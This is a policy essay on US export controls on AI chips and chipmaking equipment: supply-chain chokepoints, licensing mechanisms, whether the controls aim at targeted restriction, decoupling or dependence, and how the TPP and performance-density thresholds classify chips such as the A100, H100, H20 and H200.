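# Decoupling or targeted restriction: the aims and effects of export controls on AI hardware

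## The AI chip supply chain and the two aims a control can have

Export controls are rules that stop firms from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without their government's permission. Governments have long used them for weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied them to AI hardware, restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later, and in 2024 added the fast memory that AI chips need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the second Trump administration has since both tightened and loosened the controls.

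People disagree about what the controls are for. The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies, and denied that it wanted a general break with China's economy. Fulcrum's 2024 essay *The “Small Yard, High Fence” Mirage* argues that the distinction between targeted controls and a general break will be impossible to maintain. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "decoupling", which some people use for the purpose of the controls and others for their result.

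### One chip, from design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. The American company NVIDIA dominates the market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts a single firm's share of accelerators at about 86%. NVIDIA designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Its engineers use specialised software to draw up and check circuits that contain billions of transistors. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists the main suppliers of that software as Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group. The top three firms hold 74% of sales.

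The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes NVIDIA's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, meaning production of the smallest and densest circuits.

TSMC in turn needs machines from abroad. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on silicon with light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The most advanced chips require EUV machines, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of the machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. These tools do different jobs, as Marciniak points out, so a plant that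 lacks one kind cannot make up for it with more of another. Japanese firms also supply many of the silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals.

Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make it, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had about 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein, working from Korean export statistics, estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. The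 order hardly matters for export controls, because two of the firms answer to the South Korean government and the third to the US government.

Packaging joins the processor and memory into one working unit. NVIDIA uses CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging, and TSMC dominates here too, with about 90% of the market by Akimitsu's figures. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping.

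Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and build them into servers and racks. Many of the big manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese. Foxconn's chairman puts its share of the global AI server market at about 40%, according to 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC interview. The factories are in several countries. Foxconn is building plants in Mexico and Texas to make servers for NVIDIA, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). Taiwan's server suppliers are also investing more in China, chiefly in components, according to Lee's *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* (August 2026). The finished racks go to data centres. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63% of the cloud market, in which customers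 rent computing power instead of buying hardware.

### Why a few governments can block the chain

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, to compare the steps. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, design software 2,030, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. For HBM, the shares from the second quarter of 2026 give 50² + 33² + 18², or about 3,900.

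A high score indicates a chokepoint only where suppliers are hard to replace. Foxconn has a large share, but a customer it refused could go to Quanta or Wistron, and assembly lines can move to another country. ASML's customers would have no other supplier if it refused them. Substitution is hard in most of chipmaking because a factory has to test its tools, chemicals and design files together before relying on them, which takes a long time even for a cheap chemical.

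Cheap inputs can be the most dangerous ones to lose. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ times 1%. If an input that accounts for 2% of the cost doubled in price, the product would cost roughly 2% more. But if nobody will sell the input, the product cannot be made. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a chokepoint is lost supply rather than a higher price, which is why a licence refusal can do more damage than a tariff.

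So only a few governments matter. The United States has the chip designers, most of the design software, many of the tools and one memory firm. Taiwan fabricates and packages chips, South Korea makes memory, the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and Japan supplies tools and materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chips depend on fewer than 20 factories. The United States can also control what foreign factories produce, through a rule that covers goods made abroad with US technology. China has chokepoints earlier in the chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.

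The steps in making AI chips differ in how much they also serve other products. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Much of the remaining processor production goes into products such as phones and laptops. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI industry with little effect on other industries would therefore do better to withhold this memory or packaging than to cut off advanced fabrication altogether.

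### Licences, and what they attach to

An export control usually requires exporters to obtain a licence, which is the government's permission to send a given good to a given customer, rather than banning sales outright. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on licence applications and enforces its decisions. BIS often announces in advance whether it will apply a "presumption of approval", meaning exporters can expect a licence unless something is wrong with the sale, or a "presumption of denial", meaning they can expect a refusal.

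How inclined the government is to grant licences matters as much as whether it requires them. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had adapted for that market. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records a charge of $4.5 billion for the stock and purchase commitments left over when demand fell. In August the government granted licences for certain Chinese customers, although neither the chip nor the licence requirement had changed.

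BIS can attach a requirement to an item, a buyer or a use.

An item control applies to a good regardless of who buys it. BIS lists such goods in the Commerce Control List. NVIDIA's H100 chip, for example, has needed a licence for China since 2022, whether the buyer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory. A buyer control applies to named organisations. The best-known instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. After the telecoms company Huawei was added in 2019, American suppliers needed permission to sell it goods that its unlisted competitors could still buy. A use control depends on what the customer intends to do with the good. Until BIS tightened its rules in 2020, a Chinese military firm could buy some dual-use goods without a licence as long as the purpose was civilian.

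All three kinds of control have gaps. Firms can redesign an item to fall just under the limit, as NVIDIA did several times for China. A listed buyer can reorganise. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed working with American firms. Uses are hard to check after delivery, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed customers in China. A regulator that keeps finding gaps will tend to combine the three kinds of control and widen them even if its aim hasn't changed, so it is risky to infer that its aim is broad just because its rules are.

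### Decoupling, targeted restriction and de-risking

Decoupling is the separation of two economies' supply chains, so that neither side buys from or sells to the other. Complete decoupling is rare, but China took a step toward it in May 2023, when it barred operators of key domestic infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The ban targeted Micron as a supplier, so it covered even ordinary chips. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the export controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the ban among China's countermeasures.

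A targeted restriction is meant to deny a rival particular strategic capabilities while other trade continues. As written, the American chip controls of 2022 were targeted, since they covered advanced chips but not "legacy" chips, the older types used in cars and many other products. According to Fulcrum, US officials said it was desirable for China to keep making legacy chips.

De-risking means reducing dangerous dependence on a country without ending trade with it. NVIDIA's supply chain, for example, is mainly in Asia, and the company is expanding it into the United States and Latin America to make production more resilient while still buying from its Asian suppliers. De-risking protects one's own supplies, whereas a targeted restriction limits what others can do. A government can want both, and officials sometimes defend one kind of measure with arguments for the other.

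### Aim, reading and effect

Any export control raises three questions that are easily confused and need different evidence: what the government is trying to do, what firms believe it is trying to do, and what effect the control has. The design of the rules and officials' statements are evidence of the government's aim. What firms tell their investors and where they choose to build and buy are evidence of what they believe that aim to be. Assessing the effect requires trade and production figures, plus a judgement, usually a shaky one, about what would have happened without the control.

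A control with a narrow aim can still cause a broad separation, because firms act on what they expect. Suppose a Chinese server maker buys an AI accelerator, a network chip and a power chip from American suppliers. Washington restricts the accelerator and intends to restrict nothing else. The server maker has to redesign its product around a Chinese accelerator. Its managers understandably misread Washington's aim and fear that another part may be next. Since the engineers are already redesigning the board, the managers have them replace the other two parts as well. The American suppliers lose the sales of both parts, which were still legal to export.

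Something like this seems to have happened. CSIS wrote that China's view of the United States as a reliable supplier had "understandably changed" and that there was "no way back" to the earlier chip trade. It is less clear how much of this the controls caused. CSIS describes China's efforts to design American chips out of its products as long-standing, and in 2014, eight years before the main controls, Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain, so some of the replacement would have happened without the controls.

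A narrow aim can also lead to a broad result if the aim itself grows. Fulcrum's essay argues that this is bound to happen, because so many technologies have both civilian and military uses that worry about one easily leads to worry about the next. Its main example is legacy chips. The Commerce Department left them out of the controls, but then began to survey how American companies obtained them and named China as the chief threat to supply. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a survey is not a control and a fear of depending on Chinese chips is a reason for de-risking. The essay is more persuasive about firms. It notes that Washington expected companies to follow the "spirit" of the rules as well as the letter. Companies then have to guess where the real limit lies, and cautious ones will refuse business that the rules still permit, which is usually called over-compliance.

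### Five tests of a control's aim

Outsiders cannot observe a government's aim directly, and a government that wanted decoupling might have good reasons to call it something else. Still, the two aims should lead to different rules.

| Test | Targeted restriction predicts | Decoupling predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the controlled list follow strategic capability? | The list covers goods that matter for military power or advanced AI, and goods leave it as they become commonplace | The list spreads to goods with no special strategic use |
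| Does ordinary trade stay open? | The rules leave other sales alone, and harmless sales get licences | Rules or official pressure discourage ordinary sales too |
| Does the line follow the item or the buyer's nationality? | The item decides, or evidence about a particular buyer | Chinese ownership is enough, even for harmless goods |
| How does the government treat third countries? | It asks them to keep controlled goods from reaching China | It asks them to cut back their own trade with China |
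| What would lead it to lift a control? | The good loses its strategic value, or the buyer gives assurances that inspectors can check | Nothing that the buyer could do |

The length of a control list is a poor guide to whether the controls target a particular capability. If a rival can get round a limit on processors by using better memory, then adding memory to the list targets the same capability as the original limit, while adding washing-machine chips would not.

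The second test is about rules, and trade figures are weak evidence for it. Sales can fall because Chinese customers have turned to local suppliers or because exporters have become over-cautious, whatever Washington intended. Better evidence would be how BIS handles licence applications for harmless goods, and whether officials press companies to give up sales that need no licence.

A control can restrict by both nationality and item. NVIDIA describes a licence requirement for chips above certain performance limits when the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the customer is located. This could be a sensible precaution against a subsidiary in Singapore buying for its parent in Beijing, or it could equally be a first step towards excluding Chinese firms as such. The third test gives a clear answer only when nationality determines who can buy goods that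 nobody considers strategic.

It can also be hard to tell what controls on third countries are for. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded. The rule sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences for advanced chips, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Such limits might be meant to stop chips from leaking to China through other countries, or to pull those countries into an American camp. Requiring countries in the middle group to guard their chips properly before they could get more would suggest the first aim, while requiring them to drop Chinese suppliers would suggest the second.

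The fifth test can also give a result that fits neither aim. In July 2025 BIS withdrew licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. A month later it approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. A government that gives up a control in return for trade concessions or revenue is treating it, at least in part, as something to bargain with. It may have imposed the control for security reasons and only later become willing to trade it away, so evidence of why the control was imposed does not establish what would persuade the government to lift it.

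## What the US government has said the controls are for

US officials have given several reasons for the controls since 2019, and these reasons are not fully consistent. The change of president in 2025 partly explains this, but the Biden administration's own statements already conflicted with one another.

### Huawei and the wish for a larger lead

The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing the company's own conduct. Federal prosecutors had charged Huawei with evading US sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice, and the officials who manage the list found reasonable cause to believe that it had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. They did not argue for holding back Chinese computing in general. President Trump soon made the rationale less clear by calling Huawei very dangerous and saying in the same week that a trade deal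 with China might include it.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a far broader purpose three years later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech delivered three weeks before the main chip controls, he said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic chips (processors) and memory chips.

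A sliding scale and Sullivan's policy have different effects over time. Suppose American firms make fifth-generation chips and China can buy the third generation. Under a sliding scale, China can buy the fourth generation when the sixth arrives, so the American lead stays at two generations. Under Sullivan's policy, goods no longer leave the controlled list merely because something newer has come out. The limit stays at the third generation while American chips improve, so the lead grows to three generations and then four, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

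Sullivan gave other purposes in the same speech. He praised the CHIPS Act, a law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking and research, for reducing reliance on foreign chips, which is de-risking. He also said sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers. He argued from this example that export controls could both prevent a rival from gaining a capability and "impose costs on adversaries", wearing down their forces.

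BIS used narrower language in the rule of October 2022. It justified the controls by saying that China's armed forces and security services could use advanced computing to design weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions, and carry out surveillance that abuses human rights. It did not mention keeping the largest possible lead. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS again called its objectives "focused" and said its purpose was to keep China from technologies that would modernise China's military in threatening ways.

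Yet the licence requirement covered civilian buyers too. Sullivan gives a reason in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, where he writes that in China there is "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs flow straight to the security services. If he is right, a control with a purely military purpose has to cover every Chinese buyer. But on its own, this argument would justify controls on batteries or steel just as well. To keep the list short, Washington also needs to consider how much a particular good matters.

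### The assurances of 2023

In April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in a speech at Johns Hopkins University that the United States did not seek to decouple from China and that a full separation would be disastrous for both countries. She conceded that US security measures might have economic effects but denied that their purpose was to gain a competitive advantage or stifle China's modernisation. She repeated the message in Beijing that July, distinguishing decoupling from diversifying supply chains and taking targeted security measures.

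Sullivan took the same position a week after Yellen's first speech, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He favoured de-risking over decoupling and promised that export controls would stay narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. He also rejected Beijing's description of the controls as a technology blockade.

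Officials who want to calm Beijing and keep allies' support have an obvious reason to talk this way, whatever they intend. Still, most of what they said is compatible with the 2022 speech. A government can seek the largest possible lead in a few technologies and leave other trade alone, which is the policy described by the phrase "small yard, high fence".

Yellen's denial that the controls seek economic advantage is harder to reconcile with the goal of keeping a rival as far behind as possible. Sullivan had described computing technologies as "new sources of economic growth" as well as drivers of military modernisation, and had called leadership in them a national security imperative. Holding a rival back in such a technology will slow part of its economy. Yellen could answer that Washington foresaw this effect but did not intend it. Outsiders can't check intent directly, but a government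 with no interest in the economic effect would presumably look for ways to exempt civilian uses it could verify.

Since leaving office, Sullivan has described the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as an effort to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict. Preventing conflict is a reason to reassure China that does not depend on the merits of trade.

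### Selling some chips and withholding others

The second Trump administration also denies wanting a general decoupling from China. After trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that neither side wanted this. But the administration has given its own reasons for restricting AI hardware.

The *AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has two purposes. The first is to keep advanced AI computing from adversaries. The plan describes this computing as essential to both economic dynamism and new military capabilities, and treats denying it to adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition as well as national security. It calls for stricter enforcement, checks on where chips end up, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The second purpose is to export American AI. The plan calls for the United States to sell its whole "stack"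 of chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, on the grounds that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals.

China is an adversary under the first heading, but in the same month the administration told NVIDIA that it would license sales of the H20 to China, which it had stopped three months earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the administration was withholding NVIDIA's best chips and letting China buy only the fourth best. He said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. Bessent instead called the H20 a negotiating chip in the trade talks.

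Trump called the H20 obsolete in August when he defended the government's 15% share of the proceeds. If he is right, the chip would do little for China's military, but it also wouldn't keep Chinese developers loyal for long, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's argument.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that NVIDIA could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the raw processing speed of the H20. He excluded NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and the government's share would rise to 25%. He said the decision would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers while protecting national security. BIS put the change into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that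 the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that met certain conditions. Another law firm, Fenwick, reads the rule as a sign that the administration wants approved users in China to have some American chips.

The government's share of the revenue is hard to justify on security grounds. On $10 billion of sales, a 25% share brings in $2.5 billion without slowing the chips. The payment does not make dangerous sales safe, and there was no security reason to restrict harmless ones. A fee may discourage a few purchases, but it also gives the Treasury an interest in approving more of them.

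In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, with a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. BIS also restated the export aim, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The text of the rule is blunter. In a passage that Johnson quotes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced "Super Intelligence" models on American chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Unlike the 2022 justification, this passage has no military qualification, and the stated aim is to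 prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models.

The US government may be consistent in licensing H200s for China while obstructing Chinese companies that rent similar chips in Malaysia, because licences let officials choose the buyer, set the terms and take a share, which they can't do when chips are rented. But officials also disagreed with one another. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added, "I understand both sides of it". BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department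 moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over NVIDIA's dealings. Domestic embarrassment may therefore explain the rule's timing better than competition with China does.

### Dependence as a third aim

Lutnick argues that the controls should keep China buying from American firms, a third aim distinct from both decoupling and strict denial.

A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if the best chip Washington lets China buy is better than any China can make in quantity, but worse than the best American chip. If the permitted chip is worse than China's own, Chinese customers have little reason to buy it. If it comes close to the best American chip, the United States gives up most of its lead. When Chinese engineers improve their chips, Washington has to permit better ones or lose the customers. The policy therefore brings back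 a version of the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, except that the scale now moves with Chinese progress as well as American. The change from allowing the H20 to allowing the H200 fits this pattern, although trade bargaining could explain it too.

Strict denial calls for the lowest S that Washington can enforce, since every chip sold adds to China's computing power. Decoupling calls for no sales at all. Supporters of the three aims would also react differently if a Chinese customer gave up NVIDIA for Huawei. Supporters of dependence would regret losing the customer and some influence. Supporters of denial would not mind as long as Huawei's chips remained slow and scarce, and supporters of decoupling would welcome the switch.

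The case for keeping China dependent on American chips rests largely on software. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its own chips, and switching to another maker's hardware means rewriting and testing much of their code. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei will find it harder to attract them, and NVIDIA will earn money it can spend on its next generation of chips. Washington could also still threaten to cut off their supply.

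The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) disputes this, arguing that selling chips does not give the seller lasting control over the buyer. An electricity company can go on controlling its customers' supply and prices, but a chip is "a one-off input" that keeps working after the sale and runs whatever software its owner chooses. Chinese developers can use domestic tools on American hardware now and replace the hardware later. CNAS adds that Beijing's well-funded programme to make its own chips will go ahead regardless, so American chips only speed up Chinese AI in the meantime. As evidence that developers can become less dependent on NVIDIA, it cites the American AI company Anthropic, which at first relied on NVIDIA's processors.

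The Anthropic example only partly supports CNAS's argument. Anthropic turned to very good chips from Google and Amazon that it could buy in quantity, and Chinese firms have no domestic equivalent at that scale. The example does suggest that software alone won't keep customers once good hardware is available elsewhere. The point about one-off sales is stronger, although a company that wants to train ever larger models must keep buying chips. A cut-off would leave it with its existing computing power but prevent it from adding more.

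American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* compares the "addict China" argument with what business leaders said decades ago, before the United States lost its lead in other industries. It argues that China already has the motive to catch up, and that chips or chipmaking machines would give it the means. In *US-China* (2026), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute similarly objects that Jensen Huang, a co-founder of NVIDIA, and others who favour sales overlook Xi Jinping's evident determination to make China less dependent on the world. Sales can make China dependent only if its companies buy the chips, and Beijing has discouraged them from buying the H20. Washington also gave customers a good reason to look for another supplier by banning the chip in April and permitting it in July.

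The effect of selling NVIDIA chips to China depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, each NVIDIA sale takes revenue from it and slows its progress. Sacks feared that a ban would fail to do this. If Huawei already sells everything its factories can produce, NVIDIA's chips add to China's total computing power. In that case, supporters of keeping China dependent on American chips accept a definite increase in that power now in return for influence that the United States may never get to use.

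### Can the yard stay small?

Fulcrum's essay predicted that dual-use technology would make it impossible to keep the small yard small. Sullivan's 2022 speech allows a more exact version of the argument. AI computing has no separate military form, because the same processor can train a model to find drugs or military targets. A government that wants the largest possible lead in AI computing therefore has to restrict civilian buyers as well as military ones. It also has to restrict more than processors, because a rival who cannot buy them will try to get the same computing power by making its own, getting more out of weaker ones with better memory, or renting them abroad. Each barrier makes the remaining routes more valuable and gives Washington a reason to block those as well. Ordinary chips also improve, so a fixed performance limit covers more of them every year.

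The controls have largely expanded over time. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its controls on processors and chipmaking machines in December 2024. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it controlled the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The rule of November 2026 extended the controls to rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term expansion "in fits and starts".

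However, the controls have progressed unevenly, which is evidence against the word "impossible". BIS removed the control on model weights in the same November rule, and it has also loosened the limits on some processors, as in the H200 decision.

A better reply from defenders of the controls is that AI computing is itself the strategic capability. On this view, processors, memory and rented servers all provide that capability, so a government that wants to guard it must restrict all three. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, took this position in December 2023, when she warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to fall just under the limit and it still let China do AI, she would control it the next day. The 2024 memory rule also supports this reply, because Sullivan had named memory chips alongside processors in 2022, before any of the main controls existed, so BIS was carrying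 out an old aim.

The reply rebuts the charge that the controls are spreading to unrelated goods, since all the additions concern large-scale AI and none covers washing-machine chips. But anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the controls concern only military technology. Morrison Foerster describes their goal as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies need for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a supporter of the controls, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that they preserve America's technological, economic and national security advantages. Yellen had denied the economic part. The reply also depends on large-scale AI continuing to need special hardware. If the chips in ordinary phones and cars could together do the same work, controlling AI computing would mean controlling ordinary electronics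 too.

### Beijing's reading and the American case for separation

Chinese leaders see the controls as part of an effort to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese ministries usually use more legal language. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who in June 2026 accused Washington of abusing export controls "in the name of national security" and discriminating against China. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the November rule and complained that the United States was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those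 of other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries.

Beijing wants relief from the controls and wants third countries to resent them, and its complaint about interference serves both aims. A policy of containing China's whole economy also doesn't explain why Washington left older chips alone in 2022 or approved the H200. The narrower accusation, that the United States is holding back Chinese high technology, is much closer to what American officials have said about the lead they want. Some Americans go further. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that "national security" is a vague cover for protecting an American-led economic order from Chinese competition. He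 infers this mainly from who benefits, which is weak evidence of motive, since a real security measure can also enrich people.

Critics on the other side think that Washington separates too little. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that America should export its computing power widely, "just not to China". That amounts to decoupling in one product, the chips. Scissors goes beyond AI hardware in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (2025), arguing that the government should block Chinese participation in the supply chains of vital products. He would restrict what Americans buy as well as what they sell, and he would exclude Chinese suppliers where a supporter of de-risking might accept adding a second source.

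In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, which proposed close to a complete break with China in AI. It would ban imports and exports of AI technology, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research, with no exception for weaker chips or civilian customers.

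## How technical thresholds separate restricted hardware from permitted hardware

BIS uses performance limits that exporters can check against a product's specifications, because it cannot directly measure how useful a chip would be to a rival's army or AI industry. It has revised these limits several times since 2022, often after NVIDIA designed a chip to fall just under them.

### The test of October 2022

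The first test covered a chip only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and reach a computing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip worked on.

AI developers often use numbers with fewer bits, which are less exact but quicker to process. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits puts the two speeds on one scale. In an example from BIS, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

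Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave chips idle until data arrives from the others.

NVIDIA's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as basically the same chips with slower links. NVIDIA cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. The H800 is also weaker at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more to scientists than to AI developers. Because the rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, NVIDIA could choose which one to stay under, and it chose the one that affected its customers less. The H800 kept the H100's full speed in AI arithmetic, and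 NVIDIA could sell it to China without a licence.

Slow links between chips turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised its computations to make up for the slow connections. In 2023 BIS said it had learned that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as those it had restricted.

### The formulas of October 2023

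BIS then dropped link speed from the test and defined two new quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the greatest number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform in theory. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in running a neural network. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Exporters add up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip, and if it can work at several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest total. They ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

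The second quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

BIS added a density limit to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 mm² into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 4,000, below the old limit of 4,800, but its area is 200 mm², so its density is still 20 and the density limit covers it. BIS applies this limit only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the designer would have to divide the original into eleven chips to avoid the limit, and then link them together.

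The 2023 rule sorts data-centre chips into three bands.

| Band | Limits | Sales to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
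| Below both | Everything else | No licence needed on grounds of performance |

BIS described chips in the lower band as less powerful, but good enough for a well-funded developer to train large AI systems. Exporters cannot use the notification procedure for military customers. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and qualify for the notification procedure above it.

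### Working out the scores

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA's specifications. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The die measures 826 mm², which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. The A100 therefore narrowly exceeds both upper limits.

The other chips in the table share an 814 mm² die design. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in their memory.

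| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,039 | Restricted | Upper band |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted | Upper band |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 | Permitted | Below both |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Restricted | Upper band |

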